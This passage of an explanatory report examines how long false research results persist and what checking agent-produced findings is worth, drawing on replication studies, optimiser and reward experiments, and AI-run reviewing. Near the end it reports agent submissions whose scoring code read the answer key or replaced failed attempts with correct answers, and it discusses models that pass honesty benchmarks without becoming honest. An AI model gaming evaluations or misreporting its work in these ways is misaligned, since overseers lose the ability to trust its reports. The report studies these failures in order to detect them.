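
The first large test free of that problem was *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, published in 2016. Its 23 laboratories followed one plan with 2,141 participants and found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Supporters objected that the chosen task might not have tired anyone's self-control. Kathleen Vohs, one of the idea's leading proponents, then led a second project with different tasks, published in 2021 as *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Its 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people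 and found an effect of 0.06, also indistinguishable from zero. A third project, with 12 laboratories, found a small effect of about 0.10, so the original idea may be partly right. Other explanations, which attribute the same behaviour to shifts in motivation and attention, were arguably neglected.

Another psychological finding lasted only until its discoverers repeated the experiment. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek, Spies and Motyl, 2012) describes a study of 1,979 people in which political moderates judged shades of grey more accurately than people on the far left or right (p = 0.01). Before submitting the finding for publication, two of the three researchers repeated the study with 1,300 people, enough to detect an effect of the original size 99.5 percent of the time, and found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

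They had expected the finding to hold. They ran the second study because web-based data collection made it cheap and because they had been telling their lab mates how important replication was. Their lab mates also knew about the result, which removed any temptation to ignore it. Without the second study, the finding might well have been published and attracted follow-up work.

| Case | Claim | Follow-up work | Years before exposure | What exposed it | Alternatives arguably neglected |
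|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate genes | Single common variants strongly affect the risk of depression | Over 1,500 search hits by 2013 | 28, from the first studies counted to the 2019 test | Very large samples | Larger samples, then genome-wide scans |
| Misidentified cell lines | The cells come from the tissue on the label | 32,755 papers | 5 to 11 for the three cases, with use for up to 15 more | Genetic identity tests | Authentic cell lines |
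| Aβ∗56 | One protein cluster impairs memory | About 2,300 citing papers | 2 to the first published failures, 16 to the allegations, 18 to retraction | Image analysis | Immune dysfunction, inflammation |
| Ego depletion | Self-control uses up a limited store | 198 tests by 2010 | 18 | Replication in 23 laboratories | Motivation and attention |

### Follow-up work that never tests the original claim

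Individual cases don't show how common such false leads are. In the best-known attempt to measure this in cancer research, the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark findings before building drug programmes on them. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reports that Amgen confirmed only 6.

Among papers from the most prestigious journals, those that Amgen could not reproduce were cited about as often as those it could, with averages of 248 and 231 citations. Some of the irreproducible papers had started whole fields, in which hundreds of later papers extended the original finding without checking whether its basis was true.

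Begley and Ellis did not name the 53 papers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the original studies or Amgen's attempts to repeat them were at fault. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology openly repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers and reported in 2021 that the typical effect was 85 percent smaller in the repeats. This supports the general concern about unreliable findings, although an effect can be real even if it is smaller than first reported.

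*The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research* (Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe, 2015) estimated that about half of preclinical research in the United States is irreproducible, at a cost of some $28 billion a year. The estimated share combined results from a handful of earlier studies of different kinds of error, and its plausible range was 18 to 88.5 percent. The $28 billion was not necessarily all wasted, since a study that nobody can reproduce exactly may still have been informative.

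The $28 billion is the cost of the irreproducible studies themselves, equivalent to the $500 test of method A. It leaves out the follow-up work that others did because they believed those studies, so a team can't use it to estimate the cost of a false lead. The same paper's estimate of the cost of checking is more useful. Replicating an academic study typically costs a drug company $500,000 to $2 million and takes 3 to 24 months. That price helps explain why most laboratories extended published findings without repeating them first.

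### What happens after a retraction

Many researchers don't notice when a paper has been retracted, so a retraction doesn't always stop follow-up work. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined more than 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4 percent acknowledged the retraction.

*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* reports that 51.1 percent of retracted papers about AI had more citations than is normal for their field, and presents this as evidence of continued influence. This evidence is weak because the measure also includes citations from before the papers were retracted.

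Retractions can also hurt sound research. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) followed papers on topics close to those of more than 1,100 retracted papers. After the retractions, the neighbouring papers received 5 to 10 percent fewer citations than similar papers elsewhere, and the decline lasted.

One possible reason attention to neighbouring work declined is that the work had rested on the false result and deserved less attention. Azoulay and colleagues found more support for another explanation, that scientists avoid a tainted topic to protect their reputations. The decline was much larger after misconduct than after an honest mistake, and scientists at companies, who have less reason to worry about academic status, reacted much less than academics did.

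Selkoe and Cummings similarly warned that the coverage of Aβ∗56 could derail work on other amyloid drugs. The team in the example would make an equivalent mistake if, after discovering that method A was a false lead, it dropped a sound method B because it looked similar.

### Why famous cases exaggerate the delay

Some false leads attract attention because they lasted for decades, so the best-known examples are not typical. Suppose science produces 1,000 false leads, and each has a one in five chance of being exposed every year. They last five years on average, and only about 35 survive for more than 15 years. A writer looking for striking examples will choose from those 35 and give readers the impression that 15 years is normal. The finding about shades of grey lasted for a single study, and we know about it only because the researchers who found it chose to report what happened.

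The estimates are also biased downward, because we can only date the end of false leads that somebody has exposed, and the longest-lived may still be in the textbooks. Even the random sample of cell lines came from a list of lines already found to be faulty. So eight years is neither a safe upper limit nor a typical value for science as a whole.

The amount of follow-up work is also a poor measure of waste. A citation may criticise a study or be a formality, and a paper that cites the Aβ∗56 study in its introduction may not depend on it. Follow-up work on a false idea can produce useful by-products, such as data on depressed patients that later researchers can reanalyse. Nobody knows what the same researchers would have done otherwise. Some candidate gene researchers might have turned to genome-wide scans sooner, and others might have tested another weak hypothesis on the same small samples.

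These objections don't change the conclusion for a ten-week project. Even if the typical delay were far shorter than eight years, it would still outlast the project, so the team has to find the error itself.

### What carries over to research agents

The main lesson for agents is that ordinary follow-up work did little to expose these errors. Exposing them took very large samples, identity tests, image analysis and dedicated replications. The laboratories that failed to find Aβ∗56 noticed a problem but kept most of what they learned private.

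Agents do follow-up work much faster than people, which makes this lesson more urgent. On average, each of the three cell line cases led to about 35 papers over eight years before it was exposed. On the training-speed task in the study by Shi and colleagues, agents ran at least 40 follow-up experiments per run. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a paper usually contains many experiments.

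Suppose agents run 50 follow-up experiments a week on method A. If each had a 1 in 35 chance of exposing the error, the team would expect to find it within a week. If only an audit of the scoring code can expose the error, and a person does one every eight weeks, the agents could run 400 experiments on a false result before anyone finds out. The history of human science looks more like the second case, where follow-up work doesn't expose the error.

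Biologists passed cell cultures to one another with little documentation, and contaminating cells spread with them. Agents also pass on faults this way when they copy a training script, a scoring function or a saved model. In both cases, correcting the original helps with the copies only if somebody knows where they are.

Research agents may also defend an idea after it fails a test, as researchers did with candidate genes. Researchers could always propose that a gene's effect appeared only under stress or in another variant, and an agent can as easily suggest that method A works only with larger models or a different learning rate. Sometimes that will be true, but it is a new hypothesis with its own prior, and the original success is not evidence for it.

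Cost is the most favourable difference. A company might pay $500,000 to replicate an academic study, while the team can rerun the test of method A for about $500, so like the psychologists with their web-based study, it can replicate cheaply. An agent also has no famous supervisor to offend and no career that depends on a positive result. If the team keeps the logs, failed attempts stay on record instead of going unreported. Judging how much this has shortened delays in practice requires looking at machine learning's own record of false leads.

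A rerun is much weaker evidence if it shares the original's mistake. Pollanen shows that independent successes multiply the odds that a finding is true. For method A, a second, fully independent success would multiply the odds by 3.5 again, raising the chance that the method works from 28 to 58 percent.

If the second agent is a copy of the first and uses the same scoring code, then in the 20 percent of cases where a fault turns failures into successes, it does so in both runs. The probability of two successes is then 71 percent if method A works and 20 percent if it does not. These probabilities still have a ratio of about 3.5, so the chance that method A works stays at 28 percent. A third success would lower it to 25 percent, because a method that works sometimes fails a test by chance, while a shared fault produces a success every time.

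Real copies fall between these extremes. Their reruns still protect against chance, but not against a misunderstanding that every copy shares, just as repeating the ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 could not reveal that the ALVA-31 cells were PC-3 cells. A second test can catch that kind of error only if it changes whatever might be wrong, such as the scoring code, the data or the model that wrote them.

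## How long false results last in machine learning and alignment research

Some inflated results in machine learning have lasted for years, although the field should catch false leads sooner than biology does. The data and code are already on a computer, so a researcher with a spare machine can start a rerun the same day. But reruns often didn't help, because they repeated the original mistake.

### Optimisers that beat a badly tuned rival

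An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Most language model developers have long used one called AdamW, and many papers have proposed replacements that are supposedly 1.4 to 2 times as fast. A speed-up of 2 means AdamW would need twice as much training data to reach the same loss, so switching would halve the data needed and roughly halve the computing bill.

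In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately, including AdamW, by varying one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeating this until no change helped. At the largest size, they predicted the best settings from the smaller models.

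None of the ten optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.1 saves 9 percent of the data, while a speed-up of 2 would save 50 percent. It also made no visible difference to what the models could do. Across ten benchmarks, the largest model averaged 67.2 percent when trained with AdamW and 67.0 percent when trained with Muon, a leading alternative. A team that expected to halve its costs and saved 9 percent would have followed a false positive, even though the new optimizer was slightly faster.

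Most of the claimed speed-up that later disappeared came from comparing against a poorly tuned AdamW. Several of the papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. That is enough to account for a claimed doubling. Anyone who reran the original code would have found the same speed-up, and each new paper that used the same recipe would have seemed to confirm that AdamW was easy to beat.

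Sophia is an optimiser whose developers had tuned the learning rate for AdamW, the baseline they compared it with. But their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. With shuffled data, Sophia offered no significant speed-up on models below 0.5 billion parameters. This correction came 28 months after the Sophia paper first appeared in May 2023, and three of the four people who made it had co-written that paper.

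In 2021, Schmidt and colleagues had already found that unequal tuning could explain most of the speed-ups claimed at that time. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues tested Sophia on older kinds of language model and found that a properly tuned AdamW remained competitive. Researchers therefore knew about the general problem but kept running into it, probably because a fair comparison takes much more work than a rerun. Wen and colleagues had to repeat their search for good settings across twelve combinations of model size and amount of data. They also had to train each model to the end, since the ranking of two optimisers can flip late in training.

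These speed-ups may have misled the developers of large models less than they did other researchers. Apart from the team behind Kimi K2, which used a version of Muon, few developers had adopted the new optimisers by 2025. Their own training runs may have exposed the weak baselines, or they may not have trusted the papers. The correction is also provisional, because it covers models only up to 1.2 billion parameters and a parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked the alternatives differently, with Muon behind two others. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to that study's much smaller batches of data.

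### Training gains from random rewards

With the optimisers, the comparison was at fault. In another case, almost any comparison on one popular model would have shown a success.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems with known answers, a program rewards the correct attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the rewards at random instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the maths benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

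Suppose method A were a new kind of reward, and the agent tested it on this model and benchmark and counted a gain of ten points as a success. Useless rewards would pass as easily as good ones, with power and the false positive rate both close to 100 percent. The reported success would therefore leave the probability that method A works at about its prior of 10 percent. More random seeds would not help. A control run with random rewards would reveal the problem immediately, and testing a model from another family might also reveal it.

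Researchers still disagree about why random rewards worked. *Checking the Checkers* describes three explanations:

- Clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model, may amplify habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it with maths.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
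- Stronger models may benefit whatever their family. In some experiments models other than Qwen gained too, and the bias from clipping looked too small to act as a signal.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mostly change how varied the model's answers are (the entropy of its output). The paper acknowledges that Qwen2.5-Math may be contaminated but argues that the training data used in the study do not overlap with the sources listed for that model.

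*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines the input instead. It trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The two inputs led to sharply different results, as they also did with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper argues that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour by itself, which some random updates then reinforce. It also trained two OLMo-2 models on identical attempts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other, so the starting model matters too.

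More than a year after *Spurious Rewards*, the cause of its result is still unsettled. This hardly matters for a team's budget, because the team can stop paying for a new reward as soon as it knows that a random one does nearly as well. Detecting an error can be much faster than diagnosing it, and the cost model's d, the weekly chance of finding the error, depends only on detection.

### Agents rerun the ICML papers

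In July 2026, SAI, a company that reviews research, published an attempt to reproduce all 168 papers chosen for a talk at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), about 0.7 percent of the 23,918 submissions. Agents read each paper, downloaded its code, models and data, ran the experiments where they could, and compared the output with the paper's claims.

*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that, among 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80 percent in only 8. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* also gives 92 as the base, but 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) gives the same counts out of the 105 papers for which SAI completed a reproduction. With either base, the agents reproduced more than 80 percent of the claims in fewer than one in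 ten papers.

That does not mean that nine in ten were wrong, because files were missing, software libraries no longer worked, and four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn. SAI reproduced 28 to 30 percent of the median paper's claims. When it left out experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had, the median rose to between 42 and 50 percent, according to 虎嗅网. SAI earns its money from reviewing research, so it has an interest in finding that papers need more review.

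Some discrepancies are hard to explain by a broken library. One paper claimed that its method trained 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the published checkpoint had 6.31 percent of them trained, about eight times as many. Another included a table of scores from a judge model, but that model did not appear in the paper's code, and no script there could produce the scores.

Cost helps explain why nobody had done this before. SAI estimated what a full rerun of each paper would cost at public cloud prices. The median was about $8,900, but 17 papers would take more than $100,000 each to rerun, and the most expensive would take nearly $2.2 million. The team with method A can rerun its own test for $500 because the test was small. If it wants to build on a published method, a faithful rerun of the whole paper could cost more than the team spends on follow-up work in an average month.

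In a much larger and cheaper exercise, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, volunteers chose ICML papers, tried to reproduce them claim by claim with coding agents, and published logbooks, which an automated judge then checked. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives the totals after 19 days.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of the 2,226 examined |
|---|---|---|
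| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 512 | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

The last row shows why this kind of evidence calls for caution. Participants produced 6,816 logbooks, about three per paper, and the logbooks for 242 papers disagreed with each other. Many tests were also far smaller than the originals. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, far less than the median rerun price of $8,900.

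An agent's report that a result failed to reproduce can also be wrong. Suppose 30 percent of a set of claims are false, and agents fail to reproduce 90 percent of the false claims and 60 percent of the true ones. A failed reproduction then raises the probability that a claim is false from 30 percent to only 39 percent. If agents failed to reproduce only 10 percent of the true claims, a failure would raise it to 79 percent. An attempt with complete code and a full-sized run is therefore more informative than a second hurried attempt.

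Both exercises began within weeks of the conference, so they don't show how long errors last, but they do show how much reviewers accept without a rerun. When somebody finds an error later, there may be nowhere to report it. *Position* (2025) points out that machine learning conferences have no robust way to correct papers they have accepted, and proposes a separate track for refutations and critiques. A refutation does little to raise d for the next team if it never appears next to the original paper.

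Easier checks before publication may help more. Qazinform reports that in a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35 percent said an AI tool from Google had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31 percent said its comments had led them to run more experiments. Errors also seem to be getting more common. A study led by Stanford researchers used an AI checker on papers from NeurIPS, another large conference, and counted 3.8 objective errors per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. More than half of the errors were in mathematics or formulas, and most would not change anyone's research plans. But 程 reports that about 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers had at least one error that could affect how readers interpret the results.

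### Why an alignment error might last longer

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to check whether they do. Its errors plausibly last longer than those in research on capabilities, meaning what the systems can do.

The next training run will expose a false claim that a method makes training faster, because the loss curve will look wrong or the bill will be too high. A false claim that a model has become more honest can last longer. If the model has only learned to avoid the sort of lie that the honesty benchmark tests for, the next version will get the same good score on the same benchmark. Users who believe a lie won't report it. Similarly, someone who reads a plausible explanation of a model's answer usually can't tell whether the model arrived at the answer that way.

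In the cost model, either ordinary follow-up work or a test designed to look for an error can expose it. Suppose that each week ordinary work has a 16 percent chance of exposing the error and a deliberate test has a 5 percent chance. The combined weekly chance, d, is then about 0.2, and believing the false report costs the team about $23,500. If ordinary work can never expose the error, d falls to 0.05 and the cost rises to $50,700. The chance that the team still believes the result after ten weeks also rises, from 11 to 60 percent.

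Guided backpropagation, introduced in December 2014, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. The highlighted images look convincing, but in 2018 *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, showed that the method highlights much the same edges and outlines even after a network's trained parameters are replaced with random ones. So the images could not have been showing what the network had learned. Some other methods passed this test. Anyone could have run it in 2014, but people who used the images had no particular reason to, because nothing appeared to be broken.

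### Evidence against a simple divide

The next training run is a weak test of any single result, because developers usually change many things at once. Suppose a new training recipe combines ten changes that each supposedly make training 3 percent faster. Together they should make it 34 percent faster. If three of them do nothing, the speed-up is only 23 percent. The team can see the shortfall but can't tell from it which three changes are useless, and may well keep all ten.

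Capability research also depends on judgements that benchmarks don't measure. The agents that worked on unpublished conference questions could set up machines and run hundreds of experiments, but R&D World reports that they struggled to decide which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and to recognise when an approach had failed. If a team wrongly drops an idea for a faster training method, it will not learn of the mistake from later runs.

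Some safety claims, by contrast, are ones that outsiders can test and enjoy attacking. For example, anyone can test a defence against adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to make an image classifier give a wrong answer, by measuring the classifier's accuracy under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the usual attacks hard to compute, which does not protect against an attacker who works around the obstacle. New attacks completely broke six of the seven and partly broke the other before the conference took place.

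Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can also have measurable targets if researchers choose them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can understand many of these features, such as those that respond to a particular city or to errors in code. After influential papers in late 2023, the method became one of the most popular in the field. In mid-2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders.

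The company's interpretability team then tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe did almost perfectly, even on types of request it had not seen in training. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did clearly worse on those new types. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported this in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, and the team shifted its effort to other research.

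The team changed its priorities, but this did not make the earlier work false. The features still exist, and people can still make sense of many of them. The team still considered sparse autoencoders useful for some exploratory work, but no longer expected more basic research on them to help with practical tasks soon. As with the optimisers, the useful step was a comparison with a simple method that had been set up properly.

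| Claim or expectation | Introduced | Revised | Delay | What prompted the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia trains language models twice as fast | May 2023 | September 2025 | 28 months | Shuffled data and a tuned baseline |
| Nine defences resist adversarial examples | October 2017 | February 2018 | 4 months | New attacks |
| Guided backpropagation shows what a network has learned | December 2014 | October 2018 | 46 months | A test on a network with random parameters |
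| Sparse autoencoders will help with practical tasks | October 2023 | March 2025 | 17 months | A comparison with a linear probe |

These cases do not show that errors last longer in alignment. The longest delay was for a claim about explanations, but the sparse autoencoder case took less time than Sophia, and the quickest correction was of a safety claim. The four cases are also well known and picked by hand, and one is not an error. They fit better with the idea that d depends on whether later work would visibly fail if the result were false. Some claims in both fields would cause such failures, though probably fewer in alignment, where much depends on what a model does when nobody can check the answer.

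A team could set d for method A by asking what it would notice in the next few weeks if the method did nothing. If method A is supposed to speed up training, and the team compares runs with and without it, the team might notice within days that the speed-up is missing. If method A is supposed to make the model more honest, and the only evidence is a benchmark the team already uses, the team may notice nothing, so the lower value of d is the safer assumption.

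### Data that would settle the question

To measure how long false results last, a study would need to sample claims from both fields at random as they are published, before anyone knows which will fail. For each claim, it would record every later test that could have contradicted it, the date of the first contrary result, and the date when people stopped building on it. Claims that have not been refuted by the end of the study would have to stay in the analysis as unresolved, or the average would cover only the errors that somebody found. The study would also need to count tests because a field may have few corrections either because it has few errors or because researchers rarely test its claims.

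A faster way would be for a laboratory to plant false results in the reports its teams receive from research agents, some about training speed and some about honesty or the faithfulness of explanations, and time how long the teams take to notice. Someone outside the teams would keep a list of the planted errors and step in before the teams lost much money. If d were 0.2 for one kind of claim and 0.05 for the other, teams would find 89 percent of the first kind within ten weeks and 40 percent of the second. With about 20 planted errors of each kind, a standard significance test would detect a difference that large roughly nine times out of ten.

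## Deciding how much checking is worth before building on a result

The team puts the chance that method A works at 28 percent. It would gain $60,000 if the method works and lose about $23,500 if it believes a false report, so it may want to pay for a check before it commits. In decision theory, the standard way to work out how much to pay is to calculate the value of information.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out how to calculate the value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* in 1961. *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford, who published his version in 1966, and illustrates it with an umbrella. There is a 10 percent chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella costs $50 on average. Suppose an umbrella costs $20, which makes buying one the better choice. With a perfect forecast, you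 would buy it only when rain was coming and spend $2 on average, so the forecast is worth the $18 you save. If the shops are shut, the forecast is worth nothing, because you can't act on it.

### What a check is worth for method A

The $60,000 gain and the $23,500 loss are both measured against working on the other methods, so leaving A alone is worth zero. Building on A without checking it is worth 0.28 × $60,000 − 0.72 × $23,500, or about −$120. Without a check, leaving A alone is therefore slightly better for the team.

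Now suppose a check catches 80 percent of false results (its catch rate) and wrongly rejects 10 percent of true ones (its false alarm rate). The team builds on A only if the report passes.

| | Method A works (28%) | Method A does not work (72%) |
|---|---|---|
| Report passes, team builds | 25.2% of cases, gain $60,000 | 14.4% of cases, lose $23,500 |
| Report fails, team leaves A alone | 2.8% of cases, $0 | 57.6% of cases, $0 |

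The expected gain is 0.252 × $60,000 − 0.144 × $23,500, or about $11,700. Since the team would otherwise get zero, the check is worth up to about $11,700, which is 23 times the $500 cost of the original task. A perfect check would be worth $16,800.

The team runs the check because a pass raises the chance that method A works from 28 to 64 percent, which makes building on it worthwhile. The team could have avoided the loss without a check by ignoring the report.

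### When a check is worth nothing

Suppose instead that the report has only a 5 percent chance of being false. Building without a check is worth about $55,800. If the same check rejects the report, the chance that it is false rises to only 30 percent, because most rejections are false alarms when most reports are true. Building after a rejection is still worth about $35,300 on average. The team should therefore build regardless of the check's result, which makes the check worth nothing. A team that followed the check would lose about $4,800 on average compared with one that always built.

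Before running a check, the team should therefore write down what it would do after a pass and after a failure. If both answers are the same, it can skip the check. With these gains and losses, the check can change the decision only when the chance of a false report is between 24 and 92 percent. Below 24 percent the team builds on A even after a failure, and above 92 percent it doesn't build on A even after a pass.

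Inside that range, the value depends on what the team would do without the check:

- If it would build, the check is worth the losses it prevents minus the gains it wrongly rejects: P(false) × catch rate × loss − P(true) × false alarm rate × gain.
- If it would not build, the check is worth the gains it makes available minus the losses it lets through: P(true) × (1 − false alarm rate) × gain − P(false) × (1 − catch rate) × loss.

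If the result is negative, the team should ignore the check, and its value is zero. For method A, the formula changes at a 72 percent chance that the report is false, which is almost exactly the chance the team faces.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the $11,700 case.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Worth of check | Higher value | Worth of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
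| Chance that the report is false | 72% | 36% | $2,900 | 90% | $1,200 |
| Gain if A works | $60,000 | $30,000 | $4,200 | $120,000 | $10,200 |
| Loss if the team believes a false report | $23,500 | $11,750 | $5,100 | $47,000 | $8,400 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | $5,000 | 100% | $15,100 |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% | $12,600 | 20% | $10,100 |

In the first three rows, raising or lowering the input makes the check worth less, because a check helps most when the team is undecided and either change pushes the team towards one choice. The gain is the input most likely to be too high, since the agent may have picked the best of many tries.

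A bigger loss makes the check less valuable because the comparison is with a team that would sensibly leave A alone. If the loss were $47,000, a team that builds on whatever its agents report would lose about $17,000 on average, so the same check would leave that team about $25,400 better off.

### How many errors automated checkers find

The 80 and 10 percent figures are invented, and real checkers vary widely. The longest record of catch rates comes from economics. Between January and April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies. They needed a way to check these papers, so in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) they wrote a codebook of errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measured how many known errors of those kinds a language model could find.

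Their first reasoning models, from about eighteen months before the September 2026 report, found around 30 percent of the errors. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent in July. At a fixed false alarm rate of 10 percent, checkers with these catch rates would be worth about $3,300, $12,300 and $15,000 to the team, so most of the benefit came by February.

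The price of finding errors has fallen even faster. The lowest price for finding half of them is about a ninetieth of what it was a year earlier, and the lowest price for finding a fifth of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

The 99 percent catch rate applies only to papers with a single error, and the rate drops when a paper has several. The models' confidence in their own verdicts is too unreliable for deciding when a person can skip the review. A high catch rate also doesn't rule out frequent false alarms, since a checker that rejected every paper would catch every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott evaluated whether the checkers' findings were valid, but they used the older Codex 5.5, so that evaluation doesn't cover the model that reached 99 percent.

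Errors outside a codebook may be much harder to find. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published theory papers, each containing an error that he had helped to identify or correct. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers is a small sample, and Toda tested the models before July. But the errors were real and had survived peer review, and a team's own false positives may resemble them more than they resemble codebook entries.

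### Measuring false alarms as well

The most useful experiments for calculating the value of checking plant errors in some cases and leave others alone. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) did this with agents that write tools for analysing X-ray telescope data. The experiment included 65 planted defects (such as invented values, a flipped sign or a test that could never fail) and 69 control changes with no planted defect.

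Automatic checks first ran the tests twice on each change and scanned for phrases that tend to accompany invented values. These checks stopped 18 of the defects and none of the controls. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the rest and caught 46 of the remaining 47 defects, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls.

Zhou tested eight models as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The last row below is for a reviewer at the lenient end of both ranges, which catches 31 defects and rejects no controls. The final column applies the rates to method A, on the assumption that they are the same for checking a research result as for checking a tool.

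| Checks | Defects caught | Controls rejected | Worth for method A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | 28% | 0% | $4,600 |
| Automatic checks and GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 58% | $6,800 |
| Automatic checks and a lenient reviewer | 75% | 0% | $12,600 |

The lenient reviewer misses a quarter of the defects but is still worth nearly twice as much to the team as the strict one. Zhou chose the strict reviewer, which was reasonable for that pipeline because a wrongly rejected tool uses up one of five permitted submissions and another review, and the agent usually then fixes the code and tries again. But a team that drops method A after a false alarm loses $60,000.

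Two details make these rates less certain. Eleven of the planted errors were based on objections the pipeline's own reviewer had raised in earlier work, so the test may favour that reviewer. Also, most of the objections to the controls were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so "false alarm" is a slightly harsh label. But the team needs to know whether the method works, and it can work even if its test is weak.

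### Reading the paper or running the code

*A Society of AI Scientists* describes an experiment with 936 agents in which one laboratory founded a journal whose papers were written, edited and reviewed by agents. Maier reports that the journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

Referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had stated the limitation. The journal's editor, itself an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

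A check with these rates would be worth about $1,000 for method A, but only if the chance of a false report is between about 70 and 75 percent. Outside that range, the referee's verdict could not change the decision. Even the $1,000 is doubtful, since the difference between 11 and 10 out of 16 cases could easily be luck.

Text-only review also did poorly in other tests. In the same project, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a basic test against text with its words scrambled. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers without running any experiments and some AI review systems accepted up to 82 percent of them.

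High marks for rigour from AI judges mean little. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that two AI judges scored papers by AI agents 9.32 out of 10 for how well the claims matched the evidence, and human papers 7.23. Yet the agents' own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The two samples were different, but it is hard to see how both assessments could be right.

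A guest editor got much clearer answers by turning 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and running them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A major criticism from a text-only referee therefore has about an even chance of overturning the headline conclusion, so it is well worth testing but is a poor reason by itself to drop a method. A team that tested only the major criticisms would have missed about a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion.

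Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026) takes the 77 overturned cases as a sign that AI systems reviewing one another cannot guarantee that a study is right. This is true when they review only the text, but the same agent-run journal also produced the scripts, which settled questions that the referees had only raised. The scripts can't show what share of flaws was caught, because nobody knows how many flaws the referees never mentioned.

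Even reading the code without running it helped. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One scoring program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

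### What a successful rerun leaves unchecked

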